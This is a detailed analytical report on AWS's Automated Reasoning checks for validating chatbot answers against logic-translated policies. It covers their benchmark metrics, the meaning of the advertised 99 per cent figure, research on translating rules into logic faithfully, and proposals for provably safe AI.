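| Revising an answer | A language model |

The logical steps are deterministic in that the same formulas always have the same correct verdict, although the solver may time out before reaching it. The translations can vary between attempts, so An and colleagues ran each case in their benchmark three times.

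AWS makes the same division in its documentation, describing the validation as mathematically sound but warning that the translation "may contain errors". The verdict is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if the formulas correctly represent the policy and the answer. How often ARc gets the whole task right has to be measured in experiments.

### Using the feedback to revise an answer

ARc returns an explanation that depends on the finding, whereas an ordinary filter might only report that it has blocked an answer. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it lists the rules responsible. For Satisfiable, it gives one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. For TranslationAmbiguous, it shows two competing translations and a case in which they differ.

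A developer can pass this feedback to a language model and ask for a better answer. In the park example, the two scenarios differ in whether the visitor buys credits, so the model might write, "Not at the normal senior rate, but you can get in if you buy 15 credits for $9." The developer's software then sends the new answer through the Answer Verifier, because the revision could introduce a mistake.

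AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends giving the language model the policy as well as the feedback, and stopping after two to five rounds. Sometimes only the user knows the missing information, such as whether she works full-time. The software can then have a language model turn the two scenarios into a question for her.

An and colleagues tested revision on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. After three rounds, the share of answers that ARc found Valid had risen from 9 to 46 per cent. The success rate within five rounds depended heavily on the original finding:

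| Original finding | Share that became Valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

A language model can correct a false statement or add a missing condition, but rewording an answer won't remove a contradiction from the policy model or supply a variable it lacks. An and colleagues found that revising the policy model was more effective when the problem was an ambiguous or missing translation.

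ARc itself judged the revised answers, so the rise to 46 per cent shows that the feedback helped answers pass the check, but not necessarily that it made them correct. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to get through. Suppose ARc mistakenly approves 1 wrong answer in 100, and a language model produces a different wrong answer in each of five rounds. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ARc approves at least one wrong answer is almost 5 in 100.

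### What the developer receives

ARc works only in what AWS calls "detect mode", which means that it returns its findings without blocking answers. The developer's software then determines whether to show the answer, revise it, add a warning or replace it with a standard message. AWS recommends showing Valid answers and rewriting Invalid ones, then blocking those that can't be fixed. But a developer could ignore every finding, and one of AWS's suggestions is to return the best available answer with a warning once the rounds of revision run out.

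It makes sense to leave this decision to the customer, because a shop may be happy to show a Satisfiable answer with a caveat, while a hospital may want a member of staff to take over. As a result, an outsider who reads that a system is "protected by Automated Reasoning checks" learns little about what happens to a bad answer.

Most findings include the translated premises and conclusion, the confidence score, and any text that ARc couldn't translate. AWS recommends logging these, along with the policy version and what the software did with the answer. An auditor could then see which rules supported a particular reply.

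A Valid finding doesn't cover the untranslated parts of an answer. When an answer produces several findings, AWS recommends acting on the worst, but its sample code ranks NoTranslations as better than Valid. The code therefore labels a whole answer Valid if it contains one proven claim and one statement that ARc couldn't translate. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS tells developers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign. A developer who copied the code without reading that advice could easily miss the unchecked statement.

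Developers can also skip the checks by accident. They can call ARc separately or as part of a request to a language model on Bedrock. In a combined request, they have to tag the text they want ARc to check. If they forget, ARc checks nothing, and the request succeeds without an error message. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. AWS recommends the separate call, which checks everything the developer sends.

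The checks take 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues, partly because of the three translations. ARc also needs the complete answer, so it can't verify a chatbot's reply as it appears word by word. These delays are tolerable for a mortgage question but awkward in a quick conversation.

### Changes since the preview

AWS opened the preview on 3 December 2024 to customers who requested access, in a single US region. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* shows that the preview could already extract rules from a document and use them to correct a chatbot. Its results were simpler than the current ones. It classed an answer as valid, invalid or "mixed", and listed the unstated assumptions behind a valid result. The current version would usually report such a result as Satisfiable.

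The checks became generally available on 6 August 2025 in six US and European regions. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) lists generated scenarios, saved tests and adjustable confidence thresholds among the new features. Customers could also use ARc with models from outside Bedrock, because the separate call checks text from any source.

Most of the later changes help customers build and repair policy models. In November 2025 AWS added a feature that automatically generates test questions and answers (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). In June 2026 it announced two more tools, one of which improves a policy model using tests the customer has written (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

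According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the software identifies why a test failed and proposes a fix in formal logic. The customer approves every change before it takes effect. This should save a lot of work, since customers previously had to diagnose failures and edit the rules themselves. It also makes the tests more important, because if a customer records the wrong expected verdict, the software may propose changing a correct rule to match it, and a busy reviewer could approve the change.

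AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still lists the same six regions and only US English. The limit on document size appears to have tightened. At release, AWS advertised up to 122,880 tokens in one build, or about 100 pages, but its current documentation limits a source document to 50,000 characters. That is roughly 12,500 tokens, about a tenth as much. Customers with a longer handbook must split it and merge the parts into one policy model, and each merge can leave two variables with the same meaning separate.

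## What the 99 per cent figure measures

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised ARc as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". An and colleagues report a result above 99 per cent for what they call soundness, which measures how rarely ARc approves a wrong answer. In their main experiment, ARc recognised about 15 in 100 correct answers, whereas most readers would probably take AWS's claim to mean that it recognises up to 99 in 100.

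AWS repeated the claim in November 2025 and again in June 2026. The June announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), contrasts ARc's "mathematical guarantees" with "probabilistic testing". But the 99 per cent figure must itself come from testing, because a proof that covered the whole task would leave no errors to count. AWS doesn't define accuracy in these announcements. It first made the claim three months before the paper appeared, so the figure may come from unpublished tests.

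### Four ways to score a checker

An and colleagues reduce ARc's seven findings to two, Valid and everything else. There are then four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that ARc approves as Valid, and a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it approves. A true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it doesn't approve, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it doesn't approve. With *N* for the total number of decisions, the main measures are:

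| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − FP / *N* | One minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of Valid verdicts that are correct |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of correct answers that ARc approves |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / *N* | Share of all decisions that are right |

A checker that never returns Valid has no false positives, so its soundness is 1 − 0 / *N*, or 100 per cent, but it is useless because its recall is zero. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", and they also report recall.

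Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot makes a mistake in 1 answer out of 200, a checker that approves everything has a soundness of 99.5 per cent. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the checker catches mistakes unless the test contains many wrong answers.

An and colleagues use "soundness" for an error rate that they measured on a sample. The word usually has a stricter meaning in logic, where a sound proof system never proves a false conclusion from true premises. Cedar's analysis is sound in the related sense that it misses no violations.

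### The main experiment

ConditionalQA is a public set of questions about policy documents, with answers written by people. Many of the answers are correct only under certain conditions. An and colleagues started with 391 questions on 59 documents and made wrong answers by altering the correct ones.

Suppose a council pays a heating grant to pensioners who own their homes, and a pensioner asks whether she can get it. The correct answer is "Yes, if you own your home." Removing the condition leaves "Yes", which might be false. Changing "Yes" to "No" makes the answer contradict the policy. The researchers also merged some contradictory answers and kept 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer.

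The resulting dataset, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct examples and 186 that ARc shouldn't approve. An and colleagues ran each of the 563 examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models first, so ARc used the rules exactly as its language models had written them.

ARc returned Valid 179 times, and 10 of those verdicts were wrong. It approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers and left the other 962 unapproved. The scores follow from these counts:

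- Soundness: 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4 per cent
- Precision: 169 / 179 = 94.4 per cent
- Recall: 169 / 1,131 = 14.9 per cent
- Accuracy: (169 + 548) / 1,689 = 42.4 per cent

About one in 18 Valid verdicts was therefore wrong. Two-thirds of the answers in this test were correct, so a checker that approved everything would have been 67 per cent accurate, much more accurate than ARc.

The one-in-18 figure would be lower for a good chatbot. If 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers were correct, and ARc approved correct and wrong answers at the rates measured in the experiment, about 1 Valid verdict in 160 would be wrong, compared with 1 in 20 of the chatbot's answers overall.

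The estimate is uncertain because there were so few wrong approvals. Ten errors in 179 verdicts are compatible with a true error rate of about 3 to 10 per cent, even if the verdicts were independent. They weren't, because each example went through ARc three times, so the ten errors could come from as few as four wrong answers.

The experiment also doesn't measure how well ARc recognises a false statement as false. A wrong answer counts as a true negative whether ARc returns Invalid or its language models merely disagree about the translation, so customers can't tell from these scores how often an Invalid verdict is right.

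### Compared with other checkers

An and colleagues ran the same examples through other methods. Several of these methods used a language model as a judge, giving it the policy document and asking whether an answer is correct. The table shows some of the results. Its last two rows are calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong approvals |
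|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations, all agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 10 |
| ARc, three translations, two agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 14 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 27 |
| Three judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% | 30 |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 54.6% | 35 |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 49 |
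| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 118 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 1 |
| Never approve | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% | 0 |
| Always approve | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 558 |

With a single translation, ARc misses its target of 99 per cent soundness and performs about as well as three judges required to agree. The solver does the same job with one translation or three, so ARc's rise above 99 per cent comes from requiring three translations to agree. That requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

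ARc's strongest competitor is the judge with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The judge approved 622 correct answers, nearly four times as many as ARc. About 1 in 14 of its approvals was wrong, compared with 1 in 18 for ARc. That difference in precision could be due to chance, so ARc's advantage in soundness comes largely from approving fewer answers, both correct and incorrect.

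A judge can also be made more cautious. A fairer comparison would test ARc against three judges that use extended thinking and must all agree, but An and colleagues don't list that combination. They expect ARc to improve as language models get better at translation, but judges should also improve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old.

ARc's rules may be useful even without the solver. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave three judges the extracted rules instead of the policy document. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and correct approvals fell from 304 to 259.

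LINC, the earlier research system that translates the rules and the question together, was the only other method to exceed 99 per cent soundness. It made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and each failure counts as declining to approve. LINC recognised only 75 correct answers, yet it would be the better product if judged by soundness alone.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

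AWS tells customers to check their policy models before using them, so the main experiment may underestimate the results a careful customer would get. An and colleagues tested this with Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test items, 44 correct and 18 incorrect. Some items were copied from the policy, and a language model and three people wrote the rest.

| | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
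|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% | 43.6% |
| After vetting | 100% | 100% | 45.5% | 61.3% |

Vetting took several person-hours. One problem was a broad rule that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel, even though another part of the policy makes an exception for people denied boarding. The unvetted policy model contained both rules, so when a test answer promised a refund to someone denied boarding, ARc returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules.

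Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. A solver can't settle that question, because someone at the airline has to decide what the policy means.

The rise in recall, from 11 correct answers approved to 20, is large enough to take fairly seriously. But people ran some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the items, roughly 20, were held out. Some of the gain may come from fitting the rules to the test.

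The perfect soundness score is much weaker evidence, because it means only that ARc approved none of 18 wrong answers. A checker that approves one wrong answer in ten would also approve none of 18 about 15 per cent of the time. The unvetted result also counts against the general claim of 99 per cent, because two of ARc's 13 Valid verdicts were wrong and its soundness was below AWS's target.

### Revised answers

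The rise from 9 to 46 per cent Valid after three rounds of revision was measured with six businesses' vetted policy models. On ConditionalQA-logic, where nobody had vetted the models, the share rose from 10.5 to 19.2 per cent after three rounds, and to 23.6 per cent after ten. The questions also differed, so vetting may not explain the whole gap.

For ConditionalQA-logic, the researchers also used checkers other than ARc to grade the final answers. The published scores imply that a panel of three language-model judges rejected about 43 per cent of the answers ARc had approved. These rejections do not necessarily mean the answers were wrong, because the equivalent panel in the main experiment rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers.

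The 14 unanswerable questions are a better test because human annotators had labelled them. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to one of them. The three judges, revising answers with their own feedback, approved nine, and three less cautious methods approved all 14. ARc therefore approved the fewest wrong answers, though the sample is small.

### Is low recall worth it?

An and colleagues defend low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary rejection. If ARc approves a wrong answer, a bank's chatbot might tell thousands of customers that they qualify for a loan at 0 per cent interest. If ARc fails to approve a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to staff.

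They use the same reasoning to explain why they chose soundness over precision as their main measure. Precision measures how far a customer can trust a Valid verdict, but companies that run chatbots told AWS they cared more about how likely any given request was to result in a wrong approval.

Whether the defence works depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, 9,500 of them correctly, and the rates from the main experiment apply. ARc would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. The judge with extended thinking would approve about 5,220 correct answers and 44 wrong ones.

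If every unapproved answer goes to staff, the judge sends them about 3,800 fewer referrals a day than ARc but makes 35 more wrong approvals, or roughly 109 fewer referrals per extra wrong approval. At $5 a referral, ARc is the better choice if a wrong approval costs more than about $550. That could easily be true for a mortgage, but probably isn't for a refund on a cheap airline ticket.

The calculation leaves out revision, which would reduce the number of referrals for both methods. It also leaves out the risk that staff will stop reading closely if they keep finding nothing wrong. Of the roughly 8,570 answers that ARc wouldn't approve, about 94 per cent would be correct.

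ARc has other advantages over a judge. It lists the rules behind each Valid verdict, which an auditor can check. Judges can also be inconsistent. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) found that reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same cases again.

### Limits of the evidence

An and colleagues write that their mechanically altered answers may not represent the mistakes chatbots make. A chatbot is more likely to confuse two similar deadlines or apply an exception to the wrong group than to turn a clear "yes" into "no". Such errors could be harder for ARc to catch, because its own language models might misread the policy in the same way.

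Policies with numerical tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions can also be hard to translate into logic without human help, and ambiguous pronouns can cause wrong translations. Hou, Erata and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, still call translation accuracy "a fundamental challenge" in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026). Besides the delay of 5 to 15 seconds, the three translations raise the cost of each check.

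Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly, because AWS hasn't released its altered version of ConditionalQA. They could run a similar experiment, since the original dataset is public and anyone can pay to use ARc. An and colleagues declare no competing interests, although nearly all of them work for the company that sells ARc.

The paper has changed since Sam Bayless and 27 co-authors, not yet including An, published the first version as a preprint in November 2025. In its abstract, they described a general framework and wrote that soundness above 99 per cent indicated "a near-zero false positive rate". This doesn't follow, because the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker approves. If only 1 answer in 200 is wrong, a checker could approve every wrong answer and still have 99.5 per cent soundness.

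The later abstract names ARc as a commercial service and corrects the earlier abstract's logic by presenting the two results separately. ARc's false positive rate in the main experiment was 1.8 per cent, or about 1 wrong answer in 56. Calling that "near-zero" is generous for a company whose chatbot makes hundreds of mistakes a day. Neither abstract mentions recall.

### Outside tests and customers' reports

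No independent measurement of ARc's error rate has been found. *The cure?* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy tecRacer, is the closest thing to an outside test. It warns, "It is complicated!" after introducing ARc as a possible remedy for hallucinations.

Mazza and Levi, who work at the company Plurai, criticise the general approach of translating a policy into logic for a solver to check. They argue that such systems can't handle some requirements of real policies, such as counting how often something happens in a conversation or choosing the next question based on an earlier answer. Their alternative combines small language models with ordinary code. They compared it with several other methods but not with ARc, so their results don't show which of the two is more accurate.

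Another paper from AWS, *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), uses ARc but doesn't test it. It reports that a financial question-answering system was correct 94.7 per cent of the time, and that formal policies accounted for 4.3 percentage points. Akinfaderin and Subramanian used ARc to write the policies, then put them in a language model's prompt as guidance, but didn't use the solver to check the answers.

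AWS's customers mostly report savings of time and effort. An AWS blog post reproduced in HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* has three main examples:

- Amazon Logistics, Amazon's own delivery arm, cut the review of a proposal for electric-vehicle chargers from about eight hours to minutes.
- Lucid Motors, a carmaker, cut the time needed for a financial forecast from weeks to less than a minute.
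- First Education & Technology Group, which runs an AI learning system, reduced the work of setting up rules by up to 80 per cent and the continuing work of compliance by half.

The post gives no error rates for any of these examples. A fast review can be wrong, and the time saved may have little to do with ARc. At Lucid, forecasting agents produce the forecasts and ARc then checks whether they follow financial rules, which can only add time. At Amazon Logistics, Claude extracts the figures from each proposal before ARc compares them with the technical requirements. If Claude misreads a figure, ARc's proof could be valid but based on the wrong specifications for the charger. The company's engineers still make the final decision, so they have a chance to notice the error.

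## Following a policy, being true and being safe

A valid proof based on a misread charger proposal tells Amazon's engineers little about the real charger. A chatbot's answer can go wrong in a similar way, because it can have some of these properties without having the others:

- It follows from the policy model, the formulas that ARc extracted from a document.
- It complies with the written policy.
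- It is true.
- It is safe, in that giving it to this person won't lead to serious harm.

An airline might refuse refunds to people who don't travel but make an exception for anyone denied boarding. If the translation into logic loses the exception, "You can't have a refund" follows from the policy model even for a passenger who was denied boarding, although that answer contradicts the written policy.

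Suppose the translation is perfect, but a new law entitles customers to cancel within a day, and the airline hasn't updated its policy. A chatbot that tells a customer she has no right to a refund follows the policy, but its answer is false.

An answer can also be true and dangerous. A hospital might let its chatbot tell callers which ward a patient is on. If the caller is the man who attacked the patient, an accurate answer puts her in danger, even though it follows the hospital's policy.

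### From "proved valid" to "safe"

ARc's Valid finding is about the policy model. A company that treats a Valid answer as safe is also assuming that:

1. the formulas mean the same as the policy and the answer;
2. the policy is right and covers everything that matters;
3. the solver made no mistake;
4. any harm would show in the statement that ARc checked.

The solver is the least serious of these concerns. It is a complicated program and could have bugs, but each Valid finding comes with the rules that justify it. According to An and colleagues, this is enough to confirm the result with a separate theorem prover. The scenarios that come with a Satisfiable finding are also easy to check by putting their values into the rules and seeing whether the rules hold. But a second prover would start from the same formulas, so it wouldn't detect a rule that misstates the policy.

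### What two refund rules mean

As the vetting test showed, Ryanair's policy doesn't make clear whether the passengers who "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay include those who took the flight. The sentence could become either of these rules:

`(=> (>= delayHours 5) isRefundEligible)`

`(=> (and (>= delayHours 5) (not didPassengerTravel)) isRefundEligible)`

Suppose a passenger waits six hours, takes the flight and then asks for her money back. Under the broader rule, the answer "Yes, you can have a refund" is Valid. The narrower rule doesn't cover people who travelled, so the same answer is Satisfiable unless another rule settles the matter. Both rules are reasonable readings of the sentence, but they drop the word "may", which could mean the airline keeps some discretion. The policy is also unclear about a death on the day of travel rather than before it.

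With denied boarding, the policy is clear enough and the translation is at fault. These are the two conflicting rules that ARc extracted:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

A person would read the denied-boarding rule as an exception to the other rule, but this kind of logic gives neither rule priority. Together, the rules imply that no one is ever denied boarding on a flight that then leaves without them, so ARc returned Impossible when a test question described that situation.

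ARc would not detect the problem if the passenger didn't mention that she was denied boarding. Suppose she writes only that her flight operated and she didn't travel, and the chatbot says she can't have a refund. Her premises are consistent with both rules, and the general rule proves the answer, so ARc labels it Valid even though it is wrong. Once someone adds the exception to the general rule, the same answer becomes Satisfiable, and ARc's scenarios can show that the answer depends on why she didn't travel.

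A policy model can also lack a variable for something important. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. ARc also takes the facts of a case from the conversation without checking them. If a customer lies about being denied boarding, a promise of a refund can be Valid, and the airline has to check the booking to find out that she isn't owed one.

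### Translating there and back

Several research groups published methods in 2026 for catching unfaithful translations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model turn a rule into logic, turn the logic back into English, and formalize that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Two of the researchers are at Stanford, the third is independent, and none lists an Amazon affiliation.

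They tested the method on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from its wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first the two formulas matched for 45 to 67 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. They then had the model find the faulty step and redo it, after which 79 to 86 per cent matched. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step because it nearly always identified the original formalization as the error. When Claude diagnosed the errors instead, 91 to 95 per cent of GPT-5.2's formulas matched.

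A match doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the model drops a condition from the first formula, the condition will be missing from the English version too, and the second formula will probably match the first. The five-hour rule could pass the same way, because a model that picked the broader reading would write clear English for that reading and then translate it back correctly.

Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to compare the original rules with the reconstructed English. The model classed the reconstruction as unrelated or contradictory for about 16 per cent of the rules whose formulas matched and 29 per cent of those whose formulas didn't. A match is therefore only modest evidence that a translation is faithful. The model is unreliable on legal text, so the true share of bad translations among the matches could be higher or lower than 16 per cent.

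The rules that none of the repair attempts fixed included exceptions, nested conditions and thresholds that depend on something else, all of which are common in refund policies. The researchers also translated each rule on its own, so the test didn't cover conflicts between rules in different sections, such as the conflict about denied boarding.

### Ambiguity as disagreement

Repeated translation is better suited to finding ambiguity. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) of the Stevens Institute of Technology used the same language model to translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, on a setting that encourages varied output.

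For 12 of the 64 requirements, the solver found that the translations weren't equivalent. One requirement was that the machine keep the dialysis fluid between 33°C and 40°C, and its translations differed on whether exactly 33°C was acceptable. The solver identified that temperature as the point of difference, and the language model rewrote the requirement to remove the ambiguity. After rewriting, all 12 requirements produced consistent translations.

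The model can achieve consistency simply by picking an answer, though. Whether 33°C is safe is a medical and engineering question, so the method's real benefit is identifying what an engineer needs to decide. Hall and Eiers do show the user the rewritten requirement for review.

ARc compares three translations of every answer, but An and colleagues describe only one translation of the policy. Translating each rule several times might have revealed the ambiguity about the five-hour delay before anyone had to write a test for it, but not if the language model produced the same reading every time.

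### Erring in the safe direction

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) accept that a translation may be inexact and try to control which way it errs. Both did the work at AWS, and Umut Acar is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

One example is the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model might translate "authenticated" as requiring any valid credentials, certificates from both sides, or those certificates plus a signed token. A solver can arrange these translations in an entailment graph, which runs from stricter conditions to looser ones.

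The search begins with a strict condition that satisfies the rule. It moves to a looser one only if a language model classifies the additional requests this would let in as authenticated too. Mistakenly rejecting a looser condition makes the final one stricter than necessary, but only a mistaken approval can let in a request that the rule was meant to keep out. Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the method never chooses too loose a condition if every approval is correct.

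Experts judged the results for 20 AWS security properties and found the chosen formula safe in all 20. Picking the most common translation produced an unsafe formula in 25 per cent of these cases. Asking the same language model about each candidate as a whole, without the graph, also produced an unsafe formula in 25 per cent and rejected every candidate in another 30 per cent.

With 20 successes out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. In another 152 cases, people inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged and confirmed that three were unsafe, so there may have been more unsafe choices among the rest.

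A formula is "safe" here if any error is in the right direction, which depends on how the formula will be used. ARc uses its rules as premises, so a rule that goes beyond the policy can lead it to label a wrong answer Valid, while a rule that covers less than the policy only leaves more answers unproved. For the five-hour delay, the safe choice is the narrower rule, which is correct on either reading. Acar and Goldweber's method can also search in this direction, but An and colleagues don't describe ARc doing anything similar.

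### Training a model to judge translations

A solver can return the expected verdict even when the translation is wrong. For example, if a language model translates "more than" as "less than", the correct and incorrect versions may both be satisfiable. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to catch such mistakes using only the original text and the formula. Five of the eight authors work at AWS, and four of those five also co-wrote the ARc paper. The two lead authors did the work as AWS interns.

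A solver labelled the training examples by comparing each translation with a reference formula. On 950 translations produced by language models, the trained model scored a correct translation above a wrong one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a related test with 488 translations, round-trip checking reached only 58 per cent.

But a translation is "correct" in these tests if it is equivalent to the reference formula, and the reference may not capture what the text means. Singh and colleagues also examined contested cases, in which a panel of language models voted on the meaning. On these, the trained model's figure fell to 68 per cent, below the 78 per cent of an ordinary language-model judge. The trained model had learned to predict the reference formula, which is useful if an expert wrote the reference carefully but much less useful if the policy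 is ambiguous.

All of these methods would probably make ARc's translations more reliable, but a language model or a person would still have to judge what the English means.

### Harm that the formulas miss

A company could try to address harm directly with a rule such as "never give an answer that helps someone hurt another person". The policy model would then have a variable like *isHarmful*. The solver could reliably reject any answer for which this variable was true, but a language model would have to set it.

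Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, found that a solver adds little in such cases. In their system, built at IBM, a language model extracts the facts from a question and a solver applies the rules. On airline baggage fees, four language models got at most 38 per cent of the answers right when they worked from the written policy alone, and between 61 and 100 per cent with the solver.

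The researchers also had the models classify workplace situations as safe or unsafe under a human-resources policy. Accuracy was 93 to 97 per cent with the solver and 95 to 96 per cent without it. The rules were simple, so nearly all the difficulty was in judging whether a situation fell under one of them, which the language model did before the solver ran.

Amazon's dangerous-capability thresholds are much more like the human-resources policy than like baggage fees, because applying them requires judgement. Whether an answer gives a beginner meaningful help with a weapon may depend on answers to other questions, each of which looks harmless on its own. A solver could combine such judgements consistently, but a person or another system would have to make them first.

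### What AWS and Byron Cook claim

Besides warning about missing variables, AWS states in its documentation that ARc can't tell whether an answer is off-topic and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text that tricks a model into following new instructions. AWS recommends using ARc with content filters and topic restrictions, the parts of its guardrails meant to block harmful or unwanted material.

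The same page also makes a stronger claim, that ARc can "detect factually incorrect statements" by proving that they contradict the policy. This treats the policy as the standard of truth, which is reasonable for a question about a company's own leave rules, since the company sets them. It is less reasonable for healthcare, another use AWS suggests, because a hospital's guidelines may be out of date. AWS's other description, that an answer is "provably consistent with your policy", is closer to what ARc does, as long as "policy" means the formalized version.

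Byron Cook, who started AWS's automated reasoning group, is one of the 30 authors of the ARc paper. We found no separate statement by him on what proof can do for AI, so the paper is the best available guide to his view. He and his co-authors claim that logic provides guarantees others can verify independently, but they also write that ARc's soundness "heavily depends on the quality of the policy model".

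The ARc paper's examples of harm are commercial and legal, such as a chatbot that wrongly promises a customer a refund. The paper does not claim that ARc prevents catastrophic misuse or makes the underlying language model safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers do want to use proofs to guard against catastrophic risks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of very capable AI should have to show that it is safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations do. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on round-trip checking.

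They think testing can't provide enough assurance on its own, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components instead:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
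- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would connect DNA sequences with their effects on people, and the specification would set a maximum risk of harm. Before the machine made a sequence, the verifier would have to prove that the risk was below the maximum.

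The guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a system is safe for *n* steps, the probability that it will actually be safe for those steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

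Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests, like the benchmarks Amazon ran on its Nova models, is level 2. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is an earlier and in some ways more ambitious version of the idea. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips, that provably meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, building each system's proof on the proofs of its parts. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are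 easier to verify.

AI systems could do much of the work of finding the proofs. People wouldn't have to trust those systems, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. NASA's engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

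Biology is harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, which was about the most anyone could do. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person could mean simulating some 36 trillion human cells for years. The model would also need detailed data about that person's body, and a scan of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

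Someone who replied to Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That requires only an exact description of the forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine won't make them, not a simulation of the human body. The objection seems right, and such a machine would be well worth having. But the guarantee wouldn't cover new pathogens, which are a large part of the worry about AI and biology.

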